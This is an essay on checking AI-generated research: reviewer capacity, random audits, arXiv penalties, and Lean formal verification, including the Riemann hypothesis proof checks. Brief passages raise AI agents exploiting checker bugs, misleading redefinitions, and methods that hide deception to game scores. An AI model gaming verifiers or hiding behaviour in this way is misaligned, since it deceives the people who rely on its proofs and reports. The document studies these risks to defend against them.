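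Review time is hard to predict. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be quick to assess. An expert may need only minutes to judge a claim that takes a novice days. Coverage is therefore likely to be lowest for new work, which takes longest to check and has the fewest qualified readers.

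A group can also nominally raise its coverage by spending less time on each review. Monperrus expects this wherever machines produce output and people check it, with overloaded reviewers checking less and less until they approve everything without reading it. In the formula, f then rises until it equals s, and the probability that an approved output is correct falls back to p, so an approval no longer provides any information.

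### What a sample can show

When a group can't check everything, it can thoroughly check a random sample and use the result to estimate the error rate of the rest. The sample has to be random because people who choose what to audit tend to pick what is easy to read.

Suppose an expert audits 60 approved outputs and finds no errors. If 5% of all the outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 good ones in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A clean sample of 60 is therefore good evidence against an error rate much above 5%, but it is compatible with 4%. By the rule of three, after n items without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With a limit of 5%, a collection the size of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts could contain up to about 36 wrong ones. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 audited outputs without an error.

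The rule assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor notices only half, 60 clean results are compatible with an error rate of about 10%. The BMJ's reviewers found fewer than a third of the major errors planted in their test papers, so an audit that is just another ordinary review would prove little.

Even a very low average error rate does not protect against a single grave error. If one result in 1,000 is wrong, a random audit will probably miss it. That hardly matters if the result is a minor curiosity, but it could matter a great deal if the result sets the dose in a drug trial, and an average counts both errors equally. Random audits are useful for deciding how far to trust a model or a team of reviewers in general, but an output whose failure would do serious harm needs its own check.

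Celik and Al-Hashimi offer a way to pick out such outputs within a research project. They use the term "verification debt" for outstanding checks on work that later steps already rely on. An unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as speculation, but the debt begins when someone bases an experiment or another claim on it. They propose that researchers map the project's claims, recording the sources, assumptions and tests behind each one and who has checked what. At certain points, which they call decision gates, a named person must either make sure that the claims needed for the next stage have been checked or openly accept the risk.

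Such a map would also show which claims to re-examine after a correction. OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts are a simple case, since two of the three depended on the third. The map can also reveal circular support, where several claims seem well established but rest only on one another. Nobody has yet tested whether maintaining such a map saves more time than it takes. Celik and Al-Hashimi would let AI agents do much of the upkeep and have experts check the result, which would give the experts more to check.

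The method also depends on people recognising which claims matter. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the company's Co-Scientist system for generating hypotheses, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output. Reviewers will miss that claim at every gate if nobody realises that the conclusion depends on it.

### Signs of strain

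Machine learning conferences publish the best figures on coverage. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), submissions to the main programme grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. ICLR's figures cover both submissions and reviewers. Between 2025 and 2026, submissions rose by 68%, from 11,603 to 19,525, while the number of reviewers rose by 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674. The number of submissions per reviewer therefore grew by about 42% in a year.

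The next round seems to have been far larger. Hiemstra (2026) shared an unofficial table from another researcher's social media post that lists 55,972 submissions for the 2027 conference, more than in all earlier years combined. If the figures are right, the conference would need about 62,000 reviewers just to keep the workload at its 2026 level. Some of this growth comes from the field's expansion rather than from AI, but it shows that submissions can quickly grow faster than the number of people available to read them.

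Some journals now admit that they cannot review everything they receive. In December 2026 a journal rejected a manuscript from Stephen Turner, a computational biologist, explaining that submissions had risen dramatically and that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". Nobody had reviewed the manuscript, and a rejection of this kind is no evidence of whether the work is right. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, adds that in six months he had reviewed 13 manuscripts for one journal while turning down more requests than ever.

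ICLR responded by limiting submissions to its 2027 conference. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and authors who have never published at the venues it recognises are limited to one. ICLR says that the previous year it rejected without review a quarter of the papers that had no author among its reviewers, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that did. That amounts to using a group's base rate to decide how much reviewing time it gets. The organisers say many of these papers were excellent. Under the new limits, a newcomer with two good papers has to hold one back.

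Outside conferences, the best evidence is a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three-quarters a week for someone who saves seven hours.

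Google ran the study with MIT and sells some of the tools studied, and the scientists came from online panels that may have attracted frequent AI users. The scientists also estimated their own time savings. More than half did not report a growing backlog, and a longer list of hypotheses is a problem only if they are worth testing. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not assessed the hypotheses' quality, although he suspects many are plausible. So the survey supports the claim that checking takes up a noticeable share of the time AI saves, but it doesn't show that the backlog contains discoveries.

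It is harder to find out how much of the output gets checked. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests and, encouragingly, did so more often when a request needed more expertise. Many answers need no follow-up. The true rate of checking could also be much higher, because scientists can open a cited paper or repeat a calculation outside the chat.

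### Is checking the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) built an economic theory on this imbalance in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. Among tasks that are cheap to automate, those that are affordable to check form a "safe industrial zone", and those that are too expensive to check form a "runaway risk zone". They predict that the runaway risk zone will grow, and that verification will become the scarce input that limits how much real value AI can add.

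They also argue that companies will find it profitable to skip the checks. At four hours per review, the reviewer from the start of this section catches an error every seven hours when the model is right 30% of the time, every 50 hours when it is right 90% of the time, and every 500 hours when it is right 99% of the time. As the model improves, each cut in checking looks like a sensible saving to the company, especially if someone else suffers the consequences of the remaining errors. In *Seeing real value from AI*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray quotes Catalini's comparison with technical debt, which builds up unseen and eventually comes due.

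The theory's assumption about human time is only partly true. Lean can check a formal proof without anybody reading it, and software can run a million tests overnight. Catalini and colleagues expect better tools to widen the range of work that experts can check, but they distrust AI systems that check other AI systems, since the two may share blind spots. The correlated errors in the earlier experiments support this concern. But correlated checkers are still useful, as the 75% in the example shows, so calling the result false confidence goes too far if people know how much the checks overlap.

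A second assumption is that unchecked work adds little value. Whether this is true depends on the base rate and on how much harm a mistake would do. If a model proposes ten drug candidates and a laboratory will test all ten anyway, nobody needs to verify the proposals first. As models improve, more work becomes good enough to use without review where mistakes do little harm. Verification is still needed because people then give the models harder questions, where the base rate is lower.

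The theory also predicts a shortage of future reviewers, because experts learn by doing the routine work that AI now takes over. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace work rather than to assist with it. This early evidence fits the theory, but it measures employment rather than skill. Referees for mathematics and science mostly train in doctoral programmes, and employment figures give little indication of how well those programmes still teach people to judge a proof.

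### Whether cheaper checking can keep pace

Monperrus's proposal to leave checking to machines has some support at Google DeepMind. In *Conjecture Machines*, Thang Luong, who led the work on Google's Aletheia system, predicts "proof indigestion", in which breakthroughs arrive faster than people can review them. Luong wants automated verification to become standard, combining the certainty of formal languages with checkers that can read ordinary prose.

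Some of this is already happening, much of it before papers reach reviewers. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) announced a week of free, private feedback for authors before they submitted their papers. At ICML, 35.4% of survey respondents with theoretical results said the same tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, but if the figure is even roughly right, the tool raises the base rate of correct papers, which makes every later approval worth more without taking any of a reviewer's time.

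Someone also has to sort machine reports. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues ran on published papers also marked which of its findings were substantive, but it marked only 62 of the 86 that the researchers judged substantive. An editor who read only the marked findings would have missed the other 24. The machine learning journal TMLR has started a cautious experiment in which each submission gets one AI review, which may assess only whether the work is sound, alongside the usual human reviews.

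The share of AI output that people can check depends on how fast both reviewing speed and the volume of output grow. If a tool halves the time per review while the number of outputs triples, that share still falls by a third. The same models speed up both checking and writing, so there is no reason to expect the two to balance on their own. In mathematics, checking could become faster than writing if models routinely supply formal proofs. Checking will be slower wherever it requires a physical experiment. Google DeepMind notes that cell lines need time to grow however capable the software is, and that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields. Codreanu expects people to remain necessary for validating results in the short and medium term.

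### Who pays, and who answers for the errors

An author who submits unchecked work saves a little time but makes more work for everyone who has to deal with it. For its 2026 conference, ICLR looked for papers with references that a model had invented. At least three people examined each paper with flagged references before the organisers rejected the confirmed cases, and authors could appeal (ICLR, 2026). The authors could have checked their own references with far less work.

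The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, now tries to push the work of checking back to authors. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, set out the penalties in a statement that FlowingData (2026) reproduces. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output, they face a one-year ban. The evidence might be an invented reference, a comment from the model left in the text, or placeholder numbers in place of experimental results. Dietterich reasons that after such a find, "we can't trust anything in the paper". In the formula, a careless reference lowers the base rate for every other claim by the same author.

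Tay notes that Dietterich announced this in a thread on X, not on a formal page of arXiv's site, though he also explained it to Nature. By July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was describing how it works. CERN Courier (2026) reports that when some suspended authors return, they will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before the restriction ends. Co-authors usually share responsibility, but when a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the collaboration to find and punish the person who posted it.

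Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the ban but doubt that arXiv can police it at scale. The ban is also narrower than its wording might suggest, because it punishes visible carelessness, such as invented references, which software and readers can find easily. A false lemma on page 30 is not incontrovertible evidence of carelessness, since careful authors make such mistakes too. An author who removes the invented references but leaves the false lemma would therefore not be banned.

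Journals have similar rules. The Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* requires authors to be real people who can take responsibility for the work, and to disclose which tools they used and where. Reviewers may use AI to explore a question or search the literature, but must write their reviews themselves. Such rules rely on the person who signs being able to judge the work. In September 2026 TMLR published an account by an editor who invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were headed for rejection. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own papers, and no penalty could have made them competent to check what they had signed. The editor already thought these papers poor, so the result can't be generalized to all authors.

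The position of a laboratory that releases AI-generated results in bulk is less clear. A ban from arXiv hardly matters to a company that publishes in its own repository. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that, at the scale of OpenAI's release, AI produces work faster than the scientific community can understand it, audit it or assign responsibility for it. Catalini and colleagues want the law to make those who deploy AI liable for the harm it does, so that insurers would have a reason to demand proof of checking. That could work for medical software, where an injured patient can sue, but a mathematician who wastes a year on a false lemma from a free manuscript is unlikely to have a legal claim.

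There is still a good case for making the laboratory pay for much of the checking. It knows how many attempts failed before one looked right, a number outsiders need to estimate the base rate. It can also check the work before anyone relies on it, and it gets the publicity when a result holds up. A laboratory could publish its failures, pay outside specialists to audit a random sample, and include their findings with the release. First Proof set a small precedent by giving its referees research funding.

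## Letting a machine check the work and people check the question

Mathematicians already save reviewers a lot of time by having the proof assistant Lean check every step of a proof, while people check only that the theorem is the one they wanted. This let mathematicians quickly accept Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody had read it all the way through.

### How Lean works

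A Lean theorem has a name, a formal statement and a proof. In an example from overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, the name is "two_eq_two", the statement is "2 = 2", and the word "sorry" stands in for the proof. An author can write a whole file with such gaps and fill them in later, while Lean tracks which theorems depend on a "sorry".

People and models usually write Lean proofs as short commands, such as one that simplifies an equation. Lean turns the commands into a complete chain of logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. Most of Lean lies outside the kernel, and mistakes there don't let a false theorem through, because the kernel rejects any faulty chain they produce. The check doesn't depend on the author being careful, honest or human, so a model can try a thousand bad proofs without taking any of a reviewer's time.

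Proofs also rest on axioms, the few assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and a command lists the ones a theorem uses. Any other entry in the list means that the author has assumed something more or left a "sorry" in the proof. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library whose definitions experts have reviewed.

As The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes explicit, Lean still can't tell whether a statement is the one its author intended.

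### Buzzard's four questions

After OpenAI released its AI-generated manuscripts in October 2026, people disagreed about how much the attached Lean code proved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, responded with a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which lists four questions to ask about any such code.

Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but isn't. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then

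aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem requires a, b and c to be positive.

Nobody can prove a false statement, so a mistake that makes a statement false would probably come to light when someone tried to prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum. One is correct, and another is false because it allows the set to be empty. The third is trivially true, because it requires only that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as high, and x can be y itself. A model could prove the third version immediately, and Lean would confirm the proof. A successful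 proof is therefore good evidence that a statement isn't false, but no evidence that it is strong enough.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, not that it proved the main theorem.

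The code must compile, meaning that Lean processes the whole project without errors, and this can take a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof's 13 million lines needed more memory than his own machine had. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

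Code can appear to prove a theorem without doing so, because an author can keep the theorem's wording but change a definition it relies on. If a project redefined "prime" so that no number qualified, every claim about all primes would become trivially true. A program called comparator guards against this. Someone writes the statement in a separate file that uses only trusted definitions, and comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement. The Lean Language Reference recommends this for any proof that might be deliberately misleading, which it says includes every AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed.

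The usual safeguard against a proof that exploits a bug in the kernel is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people. If the kernels disagree, at least one of them has a bug, as Lean (2026) points out in a presentation.

Only the first question calls for human judgement about mathematics, while the other three need computers and somebody willing to run them. Buzzard had no reason to think OpenAI's code would fail, but nobody had yet run the tests for many of the papers.

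### How often formal statements go wrong

Statements written by models compile much more often than they are correct. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. Its code compiled for 87.2% of them but matched the original meaning for only 57.7%, so about a third of what compiled was wrong. Adding a model as a judge helps, but some wrong statements still pass. In *FormalEvolve* (2026), people examined 150 statements that automatic judges had approved and found 128 of them faithful.

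Experts make mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 papers in Lean by hand, and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra audit the files, and the audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven more cases, the published theorem was false as written because it left out a condition, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems bounds a positive number by a multiple of a logarithm that is zero in the smallest case.

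An error rate of 22% is surprisingly high after careful review by people who knew both the mathematics and Lean. The problem extends beyond this team. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, has merged 511 corrections of this kind.

The audits also show that models can be very useful for checking statements, and Browning and colleagues know of no further mistakes since they released the files. But a human still has to make the final decision. *M2F* (2026) lets models sort statements for review but relies on a human expert to accept them, because the reviewing models may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the statements. Missed errors do more harm than false alarms. *Fyan* (2026) explains that a false alarm leads to one more round of revision, while a missed error passes into every later proof that uses the statement, and no later step rechecks the statement.

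Reviewers can test a statement as well as read it. Che and colleagues built a tool that lets a reviewer remove a condition and see whether the theorem still holds. Their example is a function that moves a number into the interval from lo to hi, with a theorem that the result never exceeds hi if lo is at most hi. Without that condition, the tool finds a counterexample (with lo = 1 and hi = 0, the function can return 1), so the condition is necessary. In a matching theorem about the lower end, the original proof still works without the condition, so the reviewer rejects the statement for including it. In a trial on 1,527 statements, 88% to 96% of those that such tests flagged were unfaithful. A statement that passes could still be wrong in a way the tests don't check.

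Approval can also go out of date. If someone later changes the function's definition, the theorem's text stays the same and every proof may still compile, but the theorem now concerns a different function. The tool records the definitions behind each approval and flags the theorem for another review when one of them changes.

### When the definitions are new

A short statement is easy to check if Mathlib already defines its terms. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, uses concepts that Mathlib lacks. At the time of Buzzard's post, a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

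Something similar is true of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and its file imports over 250,000 lines from that library. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they define the groups on the list, including the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

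That is better evidence here than for many theorems. The classification is a claim that the list is complete, so if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing and the claim would be false. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines to check for that.

Much current research is not yet at this stage. Browning and colleagues rated 207 recent papers by how hard it would be to state their main theorems in Lean. They formalised 36 of the 40 in the easiest grade and none of the 74 in the two hardest. An AI system that invents its own concepts would leave people with the most to check, because no library could already contain vetted definitions of those concepts.

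A paper's written proof can be wrong even when the Lean proof that comes with it is valid, though readers may assume that Lean has checked both. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, so the code compiled even though the written proof was still wrong.

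Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function to get a certain bound, while the closest Lean version needs five. They don't claim that the written lemma is false, but a mathematician who takes it from the paper is relying on something that Lean has not checked.

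They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a computer program will stop. This is the worst case for a machine that has only the text. People can also ask a paper's authors what a theorem means, as Browning and colleagues did when they could not tell.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's proof was an extreme test of all four questions. Alpöge released only Lean code because, as Torres reports, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. So there was no paper that could differ from the code, but also nothing a referee could reasonably read.

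The first question was unusually easy, because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected with how the prime numbers are spread out. The Lean statement is that if the function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1), then the real part of s is 1/2. The expression −2(n + 1) covers the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the same feature that spoils Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but has one in Lean, which requires every function to have a value everywhere. This definition was in the library before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

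Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the other checks as they finished. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of release and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so no one had tampered with its definitions. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the others who rebuilt the proof obtained the same raw file. Volunteers also wrote a file containing only the statement and a link to Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

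For the last question, an independent kernel called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five files that exceeded its default limit on computing steps, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they could not handle one construction in the proof, but no checker rejected any part of it.

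Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent from the same family of models that had worked on the proof. This would seriously weaken a prose review, since models tend to accept their own errors. But here the kernels determined the results, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory could download the files and repeat the checks.

Most of the mathematical judgement behind the Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate went into a one-line statement and the definitions it uses, before the proof existed. The name of the result still needed some care, because mathematicians also described the release as a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which can refer to various families of functions. Sutherland specifies that the code covers one of these, the Dirichlet L-functions. The communities' certificate is for the original Riemann Hypothesis.

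### Bugs in the checker

The fourth question had become more pressing a few months earlier, when people found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. Some people worried that an agent facing a hard theorem might exploit a bug instead of proving it. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

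Running several kernels protects against programming mistakes, because different programmers are unlikely to make the same one. It offers less protection against a flaw in Lean's logic, since all the kernels apply the same rules. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) explains that this proof assumes set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent, and that it doesn't cover the compiler and other software needed to run con-leche. To reduce the risk from bugs in that software, Breitner made con-ron, a version in another programming language whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

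Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. This is slightly circular, because a bug in the kernel could have let through a faulty proof about con-leche. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have passed all the checkers only if several unrelated failures had coincided. Here too, someone has to read the formal statement of con-leche's reliability and decide whether it is the right guarantee.

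Size may soon be a bigger practical problem than bugs. De Moura, who created Lean, mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. The current way of running outside kernels won't work at that scale.

### A proof that nobody understands

Some philosophers and mathematicians think a Lean certificate leaves out the main thing people want from a proof. In *After Math* (2026), Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make this argument about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can understand, share and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first grasping why the theorem was true. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, which they think provides an answer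 to a problem but not a solution.

After Alpöge's announcement, De Toffoli and Duede added in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof normally lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can go through it themselves. No one can do that with 17 million lines, so people have to trust the software instead. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) likewise distinguish a proof's formal correctness from its value for the purposes that proofs serve in mathematics.

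De Toffoli and Duede accept that Lean provides certainty. They also point out that understanding without correctness causes problems, because a grand idea with an incomplete proof can delay progress in a field. Their objection therefore concerns what mathematicians still lack once they know the Riemann hypothesis is true.

One reply is that how much this matters depends on what the theorem is for. *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* distinguishes between using a proof to convince people that a claim is valid and using it to help them understand the claim. An engineer or mathematician who only needs a theorem as a tool may be content to know that it is valid. But mathematicians have long hoped that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would teach them something about the primes.

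Another reply is that understanding can come later. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how well people have "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow is readable, a new Navier–Stokes proof is readable in principle but needs rewriting, and Alpöge's proof exists only in Lean. Tao expects the last to take some time to digest, but notes that mathematicians can at least ask its human author. Readers began working through it within days. An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and traces the main difficulty to a single estimate. Mapping an argument is still far from understanding it, but readers don't have to wonder at each step whether the proof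 will fail.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven mathematicians who work on formal proofs, take a middle position in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They acknowledge that the Lean check was important for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible. But they see little lasting value in Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, since hardly anyone doubted the theorem and few people will use the code. In an earlier project on sphere packing, a team received AI-written formal proofs and found it easier to discard them and start again than to clean them up. Avigad and colleagues want formal libraries that people can explore and build on. Creating them takes more work than certifying proofs, and a kernel can't check whether a library is useful in that way.

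### Outside mathematics

Scientists could try the same division of labour, but their conclusions depend on facts about the world as well as on logic. Medvedev and colleagues built a system in which a model proposes the assumptions needed to answer a scientific question, a person accepts or rejects them, and Lean checks that the conclusion follows. They tried it on four small tasks, each with two agents, one built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol.

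| Task | Claude: lines in full proof | Claude: lines a person read | GPT: lines in full proof | GPT: lines a person read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the colour of the next ball from a box | 363 | 23 | 289 | 24 |
| Estimate the fish in a lake | 428 | 97 | 207 | 39 |
| Decide when to salt heating water | 329 | 41 | 273 | 27 |
| Predict how long coffee takes to cool | 115 | 25 | 273 | 16 |

All eight attempts ended with a correct answer and a valid proof. The person read between 6% and 23% of the lines, but those lines contained the difficult judgements. For example, in a simplified version of the first task, a box holds 50 balls, 40 of them black, and someone draws ten black ones. The chance that the next ball is black is 30 in 40, or 75%, if the drawn balls stay out of the box, and 80% if each one is put back. Lean would accept a proof of either answer from the matching assumption, so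 a person has to know whether the balls were put back.

A person therefore had to certify that the assumptions described the world and that the conclusion answered the question. On the fish task, one agent's work took six rounds of human review. A reviewer could recognise a bad assumption in these familiar problems, but frontier research is harder to review because scientists often disagree about which assumptions are right. Much of science also works from observations to theories, and no amount of data logically proves a theory. Lean can confirm that a theory predicts certain results, or that a conclusion follows from an assumed probability model, but researchers have to choose the theory or the model.

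Software fits the method better because a program is already a formal object. A proof can also cover every input that its assumptions allow, whereas agents' own tests often cover too few situations. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. Claude first had to fix bugs in some of the libraries. This kind of work used to be slow. The best-known example, the operating system kernel seL4, took 20 person-years to verify.

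In each case someone has to decide whether the proven property is the one that users need. For one library, Claude proved that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error. The proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size, and it doesn't show that the library calculates the right results. Anyone who relies on the proof has to know these limits and judge whether they matter for the intended use.

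An earlier case shows what can happen outside such limits. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI model converted the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the new code correct. Soon afterwards, the blog kirancodes.me reported two faults found by automated testing with malformed files. One was in a part of the program that the specification did not cover, and the other was in the general software that runs Lean programs. Neither contradicted a proof, but a resulting crash would still have mattered to users.

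Many research questions have no formal specification, but researchers can sometimes agree on how to score the answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Measurements showed which methods worked, so nobody had to rate the proposals by how promising they looked.

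When research is judged by a score, people do most of their judging before the research begins. Someone had to certify that each score measured deception or sycophancy, and that a method could not improve it just by teaching a model to hide the behaviour. A score gives less assurance than a Lean proof, which establishes its formal statement completely, because a score usually covers only a sample of a model's behaviour. A good result on the sample may not hold in other situations, and a method that works on small models may not work on large ones. The agents also had the advantage of working on failures that people had already described well enough to measure. No such measure existed for the safety proposals that Baig and colleagues studied, so expert opinion had to be used instead.
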